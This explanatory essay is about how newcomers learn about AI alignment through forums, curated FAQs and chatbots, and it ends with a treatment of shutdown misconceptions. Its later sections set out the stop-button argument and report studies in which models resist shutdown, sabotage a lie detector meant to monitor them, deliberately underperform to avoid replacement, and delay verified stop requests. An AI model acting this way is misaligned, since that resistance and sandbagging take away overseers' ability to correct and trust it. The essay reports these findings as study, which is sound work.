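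It depends, though, on whether earlier readers could tell good answers from bad ones. Mengsu Chen, Felix Fischer and colleagues tested this in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019). They collected 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing security-related code, such as code for encryption, and judged 785 secure and 644 insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, and about twice as many views. Among answers by users with very high reputations, 34% were insecure.

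This shows that a high score was no sign of safety. The likely reason is that insecure code usually runs well. A programmer tries it, sees it work and votes for it, and the flaw shows up only if somebody attacks the program. The scores don't mean that programmers like insecure code, because more people had seen the insecure answers, which gave those answers more chances to collect votes. A few very popular answers can also pull up an average.

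Early votes also influence later ones. *Social Influence Bias* (2013), by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, describes an experiment on a news site where readers voted on each other's comments. The researchers chose some of 101,281 comments at random and gave each a single fake upvote as soon as it appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote one of these comments than an untouched one, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Since the comments were chosen at random, quality can't explain the difference. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

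Neither study was about alignment, where votes are probably even less reliable. Programmers can test an answer by running the code, but readers have no superintelligence on which to test an explanation of why one would resist shutdown, so they mostly vote on whether the explanation is clear and sounds right. Votes may still help with simpler questions, such as whether an answer describes Bostrom's argument correctly, because anyone who has read Bostrom can check that.

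### How some answers have aged

In May 2018, users of Slashdot, an old technology news forum, discussed whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics could keep AI safe. One reply, which received the maximum score of five and the label "Insightful", pointed out that Asimov wrote stories to expose the flaws in his laws. A follow-up suggested getting around the laws by telling a combat drone that it is playing a game, then carrying out its moves in reality (Slashdot, 2018). Both replies are still right, because the first is about what Asimov wrote and the second doesn't depend on how anyone builds the drone.

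*Do the Three Laws of Robotics make sense*, a thread on another general forum, the Straight Dope, made a more technical argument. It said that nobody could simply program the laws into an AI, because people don't tell an AI what they want in English. They write a reward function, which turns the results of its actions into a score. That was a fair description of game-playing programs like the one that drove its boat in circles, but it doesn't fit today's AI models well, because companies write long instructions and statements of principle for them in ordinary English and train them to follow these. The thread's conclusion has held up better than its reasoning, since a model that can read a rule may still break it, like the one that wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened the file.

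News can also make an answer outdated. In an EA Forum thread for beginners, somebody asked what would make people less worried about AI safety. One reply's list included a major power making safety a priority and "More SBFs entering the funding ecosystem." SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was then giving large sums to effective altruist causes. His company collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

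A good answer to the question about the off switch is longer now than it used to be. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies are building ways to stop AI systems in an emergency, but no single switch does it. A company can turn off individual servers, but the most powerful systems run across many computers at once. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. An old answer that says "just unplug it" is too confident, and so is one that says nobody could stop such a system, but readers who want a clear yes or no may still vote for either.

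### Reddit

On Reddit, anyone with an account can vote straight away. The site is divided into communities called subreddits, each with volunteer moderators who write its rules and remove posts that break them.

The best-known answer about alignment on Reddit came from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who replied to questions from users of the science subreddit in October 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* reproduces the exchange ("AMA" stands for "ask me anything"). One question came from a teacher whose classes on AI kept turning into arguments about the *Terminator* films. Hawking answered that the danger was competence, not malice. A superintelligent AI would be very good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. He compared people to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project run by someone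 who has nothing against ants.

Another person asked how a creature could become more intelligent than its creator. Hawking replied that humans had evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors. Both answers are still sound, and the one about ants remains among the shortest good explanations of the problem. Its popularity is not much evidence about Reddit's voting, though, since users would have upvoted almost anything Hawking wrote because of his name.

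r/ControlProblem is the subreddit for alignment itself. Its name comes from an older term for the problem of keeping a superintelligent AI under control. For a time its moderators let people comment only after they had gone through an automatic approval process with a short online quiz on the basics. A newcomer who wanted to ask why nobody could pull the plug therefore had to learn a little of the subject first. The quiz kept out people who wouldn't spend a few minutes on it, and presumably some curious people as well.

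Some evidence suggests that members like rules of this kind. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) compared 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits with the way members talked about how moderators ran each community. Rules about who may take part were among those most strongly associated with favourable comments. When moderators added a new rule, opinions improved at once, but the improvement faded after about six months. These opinions came from existing members, so somebody who gave up on a quiz and left would hardly appear in the data.

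People on such sites also share the videos. On Lemmy, a network of forums much like Reddit, one user explained the paperclip example. Another thought it too simple for advanced systems and linked to Computerphile's two videos about stop buttons. This user warned that the videos were about six years old and that someone might have solved the problem since, a caution that most old answers lack. The reply was acceptable on Lemmy, but on Stack Exchange an answer with little more than a link would risk deletion.

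### LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, run on much the same software. Votes there add up to karma, a running score for each post, comment and user. Votes from users with a lot of karma add more points than votes from newcomers, so established members have more influence on the ranking. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. A useful objection can therefore score well even when most voters think it is mistaken, a distinction that a single Stack Exchange score can't show.

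The Alignment Forum is a level above LessWrong and is meant mainly for researchers. According to its page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, between 50 and 100 members can post there without review and promote other people's work to it. Most of them work at research organisations or with people who do. The page advises everyone else to start on LessWrong, where they can get feedback and members may notice good work.

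Starting on LessWrong is also hard. The moderators advise people to treat a first post like a university application. In a 2023 announcement, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, they said that for the time being they would strongly downvote new material below their standard, and that they hoped to publish a list of what they rejected so others could check their decisions. In the discussion about how much a newcomer should know, one participant favoured a high bar of 80 to 100% of "the sequences", Yudkowsky's hundreds of collected essays on rationality.

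The EA Forum presents itself as gentler. Its user guide says that most people overestimate how strict the forum is and that unpolished ideas are welcome. A newcomer may still feel corrected, even by a polite reply. *AI safety for dummies like me* argued there that people can't keep managing ever more power at an ever faster rate. One reader agreed that dangerous technologies would probably keep coming, but objected to the wording's "dystopian/doomsday connotation" and preferred specific analysis of risks and benefits.

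Members of both forums knew that beginners found them intimidating. In June 2022 LessWrong hosted the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and by 2023 Miles's team was starting new threads every month on both sites. The rules were nearly the opposite of Stack Exchange's. People didn't need to know anything about the subject or search for an earlier answer first, and they could ask a question they could already answer, just to see how others would explain it. The organisers told readers to think very carefully before downvoting anything. They planned to reuse the best answers on aisafety.info, the team's collection of questions and answers.

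Some excellent questions in the June 2022 thread challenged assumptions behind the classic arguments, which regulars who have used those arguments for years may have stopped noticing. One person asked why anyone assumes that an AGI would be a utility maximiser, a system that, like the stamp collector's machine, always picks the action with the highest score. The asker pointed out that humans are among the most intelligent things that exist and don't behave like that, and that organisations such as the FDA or the UN don't seem to come much closer, despite having more computing power than any one person. An anonymous asker raised the same doubt by asking what would make an AI different from a calculator or the video game *The Witcher 3*, which just carry out steps. Another person asked how anyone had measured the "space of possible minds" before declaring that human-like minds took up only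 a tiny dot in it.

One person in the May 2023 thread on the EA Forum said they had read one article and concluded that everyone was going to die, then read another and concluded that everything was fine. They asked for a beginner's explanation of where the two sides began to disagree. Ranking by votes could not have settled this for them, because they found each article convincing and couldn't yet judge either one.

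The threads didn't always give useful answers. In *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, one user reposted a batch of questions because the earlier answers hadn't been satisfactory. Other answers were hard to follow. One reply to a beginner began clearly, explaining that the danger comes from agents with goals of their own, not from tools, and predicting that people would have strong incentives to build agents because they are more useful. That prediction was right. A few lines later, the same reply described "internally targetable maximization-flavored search" as a mechanism that training would stumble on and reinforce. Hardly anyone who needed a thread for basic questions could have worked out that this means, roughly, that training tends to produce systems that look for the best way to reach a goal, whatever the goal is.

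### When everyone shares an assumption

The main strength of the specialist forums is the quality of the replies, but the people replying tend to agree with each other about where to start, which is the main weakness. One long exchange in an EA Forum thread shows both. A user asked why alignment researchers talk only about human values, when advanced AI will also affect trillions of animals. The first person to reply said that the hard part is aligning an AI with any values at all, that choosing whose values is a smaller problem, and that researchers say "human values" mostly because they are talking to humans.

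The asker didn't accept this, arguing that people's values conflict, that some people would gladly use AI to kill others, and that nobody had shown that a method that worked for one person would work for eight billion. Miles himself joined in and wrote that a single human is already a barely coherent mess of conflicting wants, so an AI that could truly satisfy one person would already have solved most of the problem of satisfying many. The asker thanked him and praised his videos but still disagreed, guessing that alignment with one person would solve less than 20% of the problem of alignment with everyone.

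Few newcomers elsewhere could get a reply like that from someone like Miles. But another member told the asker that anyone who understood the literature could easily infer the usual view. The asker replied that they were moderately familiar with the literature and disagreed with some of its assumptions. A newcomer reading the thread might easily have mistaken the disagreement for ignorance.

A more sympathetic member admitted that researchers hold this view partly for a practical reason, which is that it keeps them from quarrelling about politics. The member quoted an old rule of Yudkowsky's for a mailing list. He had proposed a way for an AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and he didn't want subscribers arguing about whose side the result would favour. Anyone who wanted to argue about it had to donate to his institute, at $10 for 48 hours,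 $50 for a month, or $1,000 for a free pass until the Singularity, the moment when machines would surpass humans. The rule was partly a joke. Still, insiders had agreed to put off a question that many outsiders would ask first, and a newcomer could read the forum for a long time without learning why.

Someone in the May 2023 thread asked more directly whether the ideas of AGI safety make sense only to secular atheists who think the mind is a kind of computation. Most of the arguments, including the one about a stamp-collecting machine, require neither belief. But the asker had correctly noticed that the people explaining them mostly held these views, and wanted to know which conclusions depended on them.

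### Fewer people are asking

Stack Overflow was already shrinking when chatbots arrived, and they made it shrink much faster. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the site was losing more than easy questions. By late 2025 it was getting fewer than 5,000 new questions a month, down from around 200,000 at its peak in 2014.

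These figures are for programmers, whose questions chatbots answer especially well, and the number of alignment questions may not have fallen as far. But newcomers are probably affected in a similar way. Somebody who asks a chatbot why people can't switch off a dangerous AI gets a reply in seconds, with no risk that the question will be closed. But because the reply is private, other people can't correct it, and the next person with the same question can't find it. The old public pages still appear in search results, but fewer people are left to write better answers or vote for them. In the invented example, the correct answer needed 35 more votes to reach the top, and it is now less likely to get them.

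An alternative has been slow to appear. In December 2025, the page where Stack Exchange users propose new sites listed one for AI safety, open to both researchers seeking help and "relative newcomers who want to better understand the space". The proposal had 54 followers and was first on the list of the hottest proposals.

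## Do curated FAQs and chatbots answer newcomers better?

While the question-and-answer sites were losing writers, Miles and a group of volunteers were trying to write one good answer to each common question about AI risk and keep improving it. Their site, aisafety.info, is also called Stampy, after the Discord bot that supplied it with questions from Miles's YouTube comments. The group kept the questions and answers on a wiki, and the organisers took more questions from the monthly threads for beginners.

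Newcomers wrote some of the early answers, so people who read those answers were learning from writers who had only just started. At EA NTNU, an effective altruism group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, four students who were very new to AI wrote answers for three hours a week over six weeks. They found this a more engaging way to learn about alignment.

AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* said that FAQs are usually either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. To avoid this, the new site would show a few questions, and opening one would bring up related ones below it. On 5 October 2023 the team announced a soft launch, with 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft. AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* asked readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum to look for mistakes before Miles sent his YouTube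 audience to the site.

### How an answer gets onto the site

In 2023, readers who couldn't find an answer to their question could type it into the search box and request an answer. Editors kept a list of questions, each with a status such as "Not started" or "Bulletpoint sketch". To avoid duplicate work, a writer claimed a question, then drafted a few paragraphs in a Google document with links to outside sources.

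The writer then asked people on Miles's Discord server for feedback and revised the draft. Once a good deal of feedback had made the writer confident in the draft, they asked a reviewer to decide whether it could be published. Miles was in charge of quality control. Writers or editors also listed related questions in the document, which the site used to choose what to show next. After publication, any reader could click an edit button and comment on the document.

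Paid editors did much of the work of improving and expanding the answers. The team called these jobs "distillation fellowships" because they involved condensing long research texts into short answers. The first round, in early 2023, offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work, and a second ran from July to October. Applicants for the first round had to write or improve answers as volunteers, so the competition also produced material for the site.

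For a weekend writing event that June, AISafety.info let people use a language model for a first draft if they marked the draft and took responsibility for anything the model made up. In its guide, it told them not to do this unless they knew the subject well enough to notice such errors. That rule was sensible, but people who are new to a subject are also bad at judging how well they know it.

Expert reviewers can also miss what confuses a beginner. After the soft launch, a reader with no expertise in AI began with the site's introduction, which described AI systems as "increasingly capable". "Capable of what?" the reader asked. "What kind of systems?" The sentence was true, so an expert checking for errors would have had no reason to question it. The team agreed to add some explanation and links.

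### How the chatbot works

A few hundred answers can cover the common questions, but people also ask unusual ones. For these the team built a chatbot, and released a prototype in December 2023. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software first searches a collection of texts and a language model then writes an answer from what the search found. AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot* sets out the steps, and an error can enter at any of them:

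| Step | What the software does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Copies chosen papers, books and blog posts into a database | The collection lacks a good critic, or keeps a post that has gone out of date |
| Split | Cuts each text into extracts of a fixed size | An objection ends up in one extract and the reply to it in another |
| Search | Finds the extracts closest in meaning to the question | The extracts ask the same question without answering it |
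| Prompt | Gives the extracts to a language model, with instructions | Badly assembled instructions confuse the model |
| Write | Produces a summary with links to its sources | The summary includes a claim that the linked source doesn't support |

The splitting step is easy to overlook. Suppose a writer begins an essay with "Many people make the following mistake," and then states the mistake at length. If the split comes after the first sentence, the mistake will look like the writer's own view in the next extract. A model could then mislead the reader even if it summarised that extract faithfully and linked to the right essay.

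Votes also matter in the first step, because the collection includes posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum only if they have enough karma. The tastes of those forums' members therefore affect what the chatbot can draw on.

In the summer of 2024, someone working on Stampy watched the available screen recordings of people using the chatbot from early June to the beginning of August. Much of the early use came from the developers, and many other visitors scrolled around briefly and left. Nearly all the strange replies seemed to come from one bug at the prompt step. The conversation summary that the software gave the model wrongly included the question the person had just asked. Replies then often began "Based on the sources provided" when the model had no sources. The chatbot also sometimes failed outright, as when one person asked whether AI would kill everyone and got the error message "Sorry,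 something has gone wrong".

A few outsiders asked serious questions. One, in São Paulo, asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its own objective, the same objection raised about the stamp collector's counter. A game programmer in Cape Town asked for advice on moving into AI safety. The reviewer found the replies to such people satisfactory. This was one insider's opinion of a small number of conversations, but the questions at least came from real visitors.

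The recordings also showed someone typing "What is instrumental convergence?" and getting a generated reply, even though the editors had already written an answer. The reviewer suggested matching typed questions to existing answers. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot now gives the human-written answer when there is one and otherwise generates a reply.

### Visitors and money

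The site drew about 20,000 unique visitors a month across its addresses in mid-2023. That October Steven Kaas, who led the paid editors, reported 15,000 over the previous 30 days, before the soft launch. Even if each of the 20,000 had read for five minutes, the total would be 100,000 minutes a month, whereas Miles's videos averaged more than a million viewer-minutes a month over the decade to 2025.

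AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding appeal from about the same time, lists funding for writing fellowships, with roughly $46,000 from a charity called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Together, these come to about $360 for each answer then live. The true cost per answer is hard to work out, because the fellows also worked on unpublished drafts and volunteers had written many of the answers for free. Another funder, Lightspeed Grants, had offered $75,000 for a further fellowship.

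Aisafety.info also received money indirectly, as one of about 15 projects that the nonprofit Alignment Ecosystem Development had built or helped to run. The Long-Term Future Fund (2024) reported a grant of $99,330 to the nonprofit, which paid for slightly more than one full-time position across all the projects, plus web addresses and other expenses.

AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal for $40,000, begins "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was down to what it called a skeleton crew. It still hoped to finish both a video with Miles and a chatbot good enough to satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One copy of the appeal shows $395 raised, enough for about two days at the lower rate of spending.

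The site stayed online after the appeal. A copy of its homepage from 20 March 2026, saved in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, shows the answers and the chatbot, with a warning that "Stampy can be inaccurate". Alignment Research Feed, which lists new writing on alignment, includes an answer from the site dated 26 February 2026. The answer explains representation theorems, a topic in decision theory that few newcomers ask about.

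### A chatbot built to persuade

Stampy's chatbot summarises sources, while one released in 2025 by the AI Safety and Governance Fund, an American campaign group, is meant to convince people that AI threatens humanity. Its makers announced it on LessWrong as *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, where "x-risk-pilling" means persuading someone that the existential risk is real. They judged about a third of its replies to be "basically perfect" but didn't describe how they assessed them.

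The AI Safety and Governance Fund also asks users, "How helpful was this?", on a scale from 0, "Not at all", to 10, "Completely changed my mind". The average was 4.46 and the median 5, and the fund concluded that people had moved nearly halfway to changing their minds completely. That doesn't follow, because the scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion. Someone who found the reply clear but disagreed with it has no obvious score to give, and at least one person who gave a zero explained that they were already convinced. The scores also don't measure accuracy, since a false argument could get a ten.

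One LessWrong reader tested the bot by arguing that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, which was still very stupid and should stop. The bot kept arguing that all six were loaded. A newcomer who got that reply would have learned less about the subject than one who was told that five, or one, was also a reasonable guess.

The opposite fault is sycophancy, where a chatbot gradually comes to agree with its user. A member of the aisafety.info team wrote in the same discussion that chatbots tend either to do this or to stick to a view already in the conversation, and that avoiding both was tricky. The developer of the persuasive bot admitted that it sometimes became sycophantic in long conversations, but thought it handled unusual questions better than Stampy did because Stampy's team cared more about linking to sources. The team member replied that Stampy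 had improved a lot on such questions, but that its answers were too dense for the average person.

### General chatbots

Most people with a question about AI risk have no reason to seek out either of these bots when they already use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Specialist chatbots once had a clearer advantage. *Introducing AlignmentSearch* (2023) claimed that Stampy's forerunner gave answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4 and Bing's search chatbot, which used much stronger models. That was its makers' own assessment, and the models compared are long out of date.

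Stampy's chatbot has always used a general-purpose language model to write its replies. The prototype used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and by mid-2024 the chatbot was using Anthropic's Claude, so its replies sometimes gave its name as Claude. The project contributes the selection of source texts and the human-written answers. That contribution matters less now that general chatbots can search the web and link to what they find, although they may find worse sources than an editor would choose.

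None of the ratings or reviews of Stampy and its rival measures how accurately today's general chatbots explain alignment. A good test would give these chatbots questions from real newcomers, mix their answers with human-written ones, and have people who know the literature grade them all without knowing which are which. The graders would also need to check the links. They might look closely at answers about whether AI companies should slow down, because those companies make the chatbots and their commercial interest could bias the answers.

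### Votes, editors or a chatbot?

An edited answer is probably the most reliable for a common question, because someone who knows the subject is supposed to check it before newcomers see it. Voters on Stack Exchange judge an answer after it appears, and often nobody but the reader can check a chatbot's reply. But editors have to finish the answers, and in June 2024 a visitor to aisafety.info found only one line in the human-written answer on "warning shots", meaning smaller AI disasters that might alert people before an unrecoverable one.

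One comment on an FAQ answer's Google document can improve that answer for every later reader. By contrast, Stampy's developers asked people to report the chatbot's mistakes through a form, giving their question, the reply and its citations, which few casual visitors are likely to do. The team also kept logs of the conversations, but in December 2023 it had no process for finding complaints in them.

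Stampy's chatbot may give outdated answers, even though its collection was designed to fetch new articles automatically. Its search looks for similar meaning, so it could rank a well-worded essay from 2015 above a new paper. It also puts human-written answers first. If the editors answered a question in 2023 and haven't reviewed it since, the chatbot will give that answer even when its collection holds something better. The green tick on Stack Exchange causes a similar problem, but a Stampy editor can fix an old answer without waiting for the original asker to log in. With few editors and hundreds of answers to maintain, that may take a long time.

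The FAQ has the narrowest range of views by design. AISafety.info said in a draft description of its purpose that it would mainly cover human extinction caused by future AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. It promised to represent all the major positions when researchers in the field disagree, and to inform people without campaigning for any policy. That covers disputes among people who work on AI safety, but it doesn't promise much room to critics who think the field has the wrong priorities. In March 2026, the homepage had the claim that AI "could lead to human extinction" and a link for unconvinced visitors labelled "I need more arguments".

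The team acknowledged this danger in its 2023 funding appeal, writing that the site could do harm if views common in the AI safety community turned out to be wrong. The site could also convince people that AI will be very powerful but not that alignment is hard, which might make some of them more eager to build it.

Open forums let critics reply, though the forum's users may vote their replies down the page. A general chatbot can argue either side on request and answer follow-up questions for as long as the user likes. The beginner on the EA Forum who had found two opposing articles equally convincing could paste in both and ask where the two first disagree.

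## Which misconceptions do newcomers bring, and do corrections work?

Many newcomers bring the same few beliefs to forums, edited FAQs and chatbots. The people who answer their questions usually treat these beliefs as misconceptions, but most of the beliefs are partly right. Researchers have now tested enough real AI systems to check the standard corrections as well.

### "We can just unplug it"

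AI systems run on computers that need electricity, and people control the supply. Companies also routinely retire old models, so it is reasonable to expect that they could retire one that misbehaved.

The usual correction is the stop-button problem, which Miles explained to Computerphile's viewers in *AI "stop button" problem* (2017). Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already set out the mathematics. Suppose a robot is making tea. It values finished tea at 10 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 40% chance that its owner will press the stop button before the tea is ready. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If it blocks the button, it is sure of 10. The table shows what happens as the value of shutdown rises (all the numbers are invented):

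| Value of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Blocks the button |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Has no preference |
| 15 | 12 | 10 | 15 | Presses the button |

If p is the chance that someone presses the button and s is the value of shutdown to the robot, blocking the button gains the robot p × (10 − s). With p = 0.4 and s = 0, the gain is 4, so the robot would give up as many as 4 points to disable the button.

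When shutdown is worth 10 points, the same as tea, the gain is zero no matter how likely a press is. The robot is indifferent to what happens to the button, so even a tiny amount of effort can determine what it does. If the effort of making tea takes away 1 point, tea earns only 9 and shutdown still earns 10, so the robot switches itself off right away.

When shutdown is worth 15, the robot presses the button at once. If it can't reach the button, it has a reason to get its owner to press it, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do something harmful to make that happen.

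One repair is to keep the two values equal by adjusting the value of shutdown as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues tried this and found a flaw. Imagine an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If somebody shuts it down, it gets whatever it would have expected had the button stayed unpressed. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it can also build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent gets 10, so the rule also gives it 10 when the arm presses the button. With the arm, the agent expects 10 instead of 5, so it builds it. Such an agent also wouldn't give up even a tiny amount of value to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button.

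*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes deliberately making an AI that prefers to be shut down. People would put barriers between the AI and its off button, then remove them once it had done its work. If the AI broke through early, it would press the button and shut itself down, which would also warn people that it had become able to do so.

The stop-button argument assumes that the robot always picks the option with the highest expected value, knows about the button, and can interfere with it. Soares and colleagues accept that simpler systems are easy to switch off because they can't consider interfering. The argument also assumes that the robot places no value on doing as its owner asks and learns nothing about the tea from its owner's wish to stop it.

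Without that last assumption, the result can change. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot is uncertain about what people want. Say it thinks there is an 80% chance that the tea is worth 10 to its owner, and a 20% chance that carrying on will scald a child, which is worth −20. If it carries on, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it leaves the button working and the owner presses it only when a child is in danger, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. This robot therefore has a reason to protect its stop button, unless it is certain what carrying on is worth or the owner presses the button at random.

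A robot's uncertainty helps only if it concerns the right question. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and be willing to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad makes the related objection that an urgent request to stop is itself evidence that something terrible may happen, and that an agent that cares at all about people's wishes should take the request into account. Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Thorstad thinks the claim that AI agents would ignore even an emphatic warning of catastrophe is much stronger than the claim that they will sometimes disobey.

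### What happens when researchers press the button

In the shutdown test from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), a model triggered its own shutdown by asking for the next maths problem. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time, according to Thorstad. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for the next problem. The models also stopped resisting when given a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

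That test used a single task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models by inserting requests to stop into recordings of ordinary software work. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the person in charge. Depending on the kind of work, they failed to comply with 0.8%, 1.4% or 3.6% of requests. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Grok 4.6, a successor to Grok 4, which had resisted most in the earlier test, failed to comply at most 0.4% of the time. The tests differ too much to show that Grok's makers had fixed the problem, but citing Grok 4 as typical is now out of date.

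Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, got much higher figures. They put 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person lets an agent decide something about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown. In 26.4% of 6,944 runs, the agents showed self-preservation, meaning they acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

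Biyani and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed to comply with at most 1.1% of requests. The results probably differ because Biyani and colleagues interrupted routine work, while Zhang and colleagues wrote most of their scenarios to put pressure on the agent. For example, the agent might learn that stopping meant permanent deletion and that nobody would check what it did. When Zhang and colleagues replaced deletion with a restricted mode in 12 scenarios, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the intended outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Neither study gives a rate for everyday use.

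People can still turn today's AI systems off, and the systems mostly stop when told to. But people are wrong to treat this as a guarantee about more capable systems, or about situations in which a system has a strong reason to continue. Shutdown can also be difficult when the system doesn't resist. A hospital that used an AI system to dispense every drug, for example, might find it very hard to unplug the system even for an afternoon. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the EA Forum, calls the stop-button argument the "reflex framing" for this question and coins "un-unpluggability" for the general difficulty of shutting systems down.

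### "It would have to be conscious, or hate us"

The only things people have seen fight to stay alive are animals, which plausibly feel fear. So someone who hears that a program may resist shutdown can reasonably ask what it would be afraid of.

Omohundro's chess robot and Hawking's ants are the usual replies, and they hold up well. To have a reason to resist shutdown, a system needs only a goal that shutdown would interrupt. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what an agent does, without claiming that it intends anything. They also note that a model playing a character with a survival instinct could do harm through its tools, whether or not it felt anything.

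Some of their results do look like self-interest. In one scenario, an agent labelled transcripts to train a lie detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In another scenario, an agent deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences.

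In other scenarios, the agents seemed to be protecting something other than themselves. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Agents defended an ordinary software tool against a cost cut at least as often as they defended themselves. Across all the cases of self-preservation, they gave their own fate as the reason in 37%, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. A stated reason may not be the real one, but an agent that keeps running to save a clinic's notes is very different from one that hates people.

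The popular correction, that the goal leads to the resistance, can therefore sound too confident about the cause, because the experiments often can't show whether an agent is protecting its goal or reacting to an unusually dramatic story. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined two earlier studies of self-preservation and judged the evidence weakly positive. In one of them, a harmful action was the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) also reviews such tests and concludes that they don't show that current systems want to survive.

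### "Anything that intelligent would know what we meant"

Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump could not take instructions in English, but a modern AI model can. If someone asks one to plan a cheap trip, it will probably guess that they don't want to sleep at the airport. People who believe that AI understands what they mean have noticed a real change, and the older thought experiments can make them think that alignment researchers have missed it.

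The correction is that a system can know what people meant and still do something else. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent still has a reason to protect its current goal even if it learns that its programmers intended a different one. Better understanding might also make it more skilful at hiding the difference.

Biyani and colleagues found cases where the meaning was hardly in doubt. In the tests built from real developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had checked the request's signature and confirmed it was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed a shutdown request and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

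But agents also misunderstand instructions. Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its computing budget and had to stop immediately. It wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", so it had apparently read the order as a deadline. DeepMind's success with clearer instructions also suggests that some failures come from misunderstanding. The standard correction is right that understanding isn't enough, but people who offer it shouldn't assume that every failure comes from a system that understood and didn't care.

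### "Rules like Asimov's laws would be enough"

Readers of Asimov's stories know that his laws fail. A stronger version of the belief is that companies could write good rules in plain language, train their models to follow them and fix any loopholes they find, and companies already do much of this.

Soares and colleagues expect such rules to fail with a very capable agent. If programmers penalise an agent for deceiving them but leave it with a goal that gives it a reason to deceive, it has a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to installing a refrigerator coil in a toaster that burns the bread, when a sensible engineer would fix the heating element.

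Current agents are not the perfect maximisers in that argument, and rules change their behaviour a great deal. Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 67% of the time when Schlatter et al. told it to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. When they added that this instruction took priority over all others, resistance fell to 2%. Yet some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the rule when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

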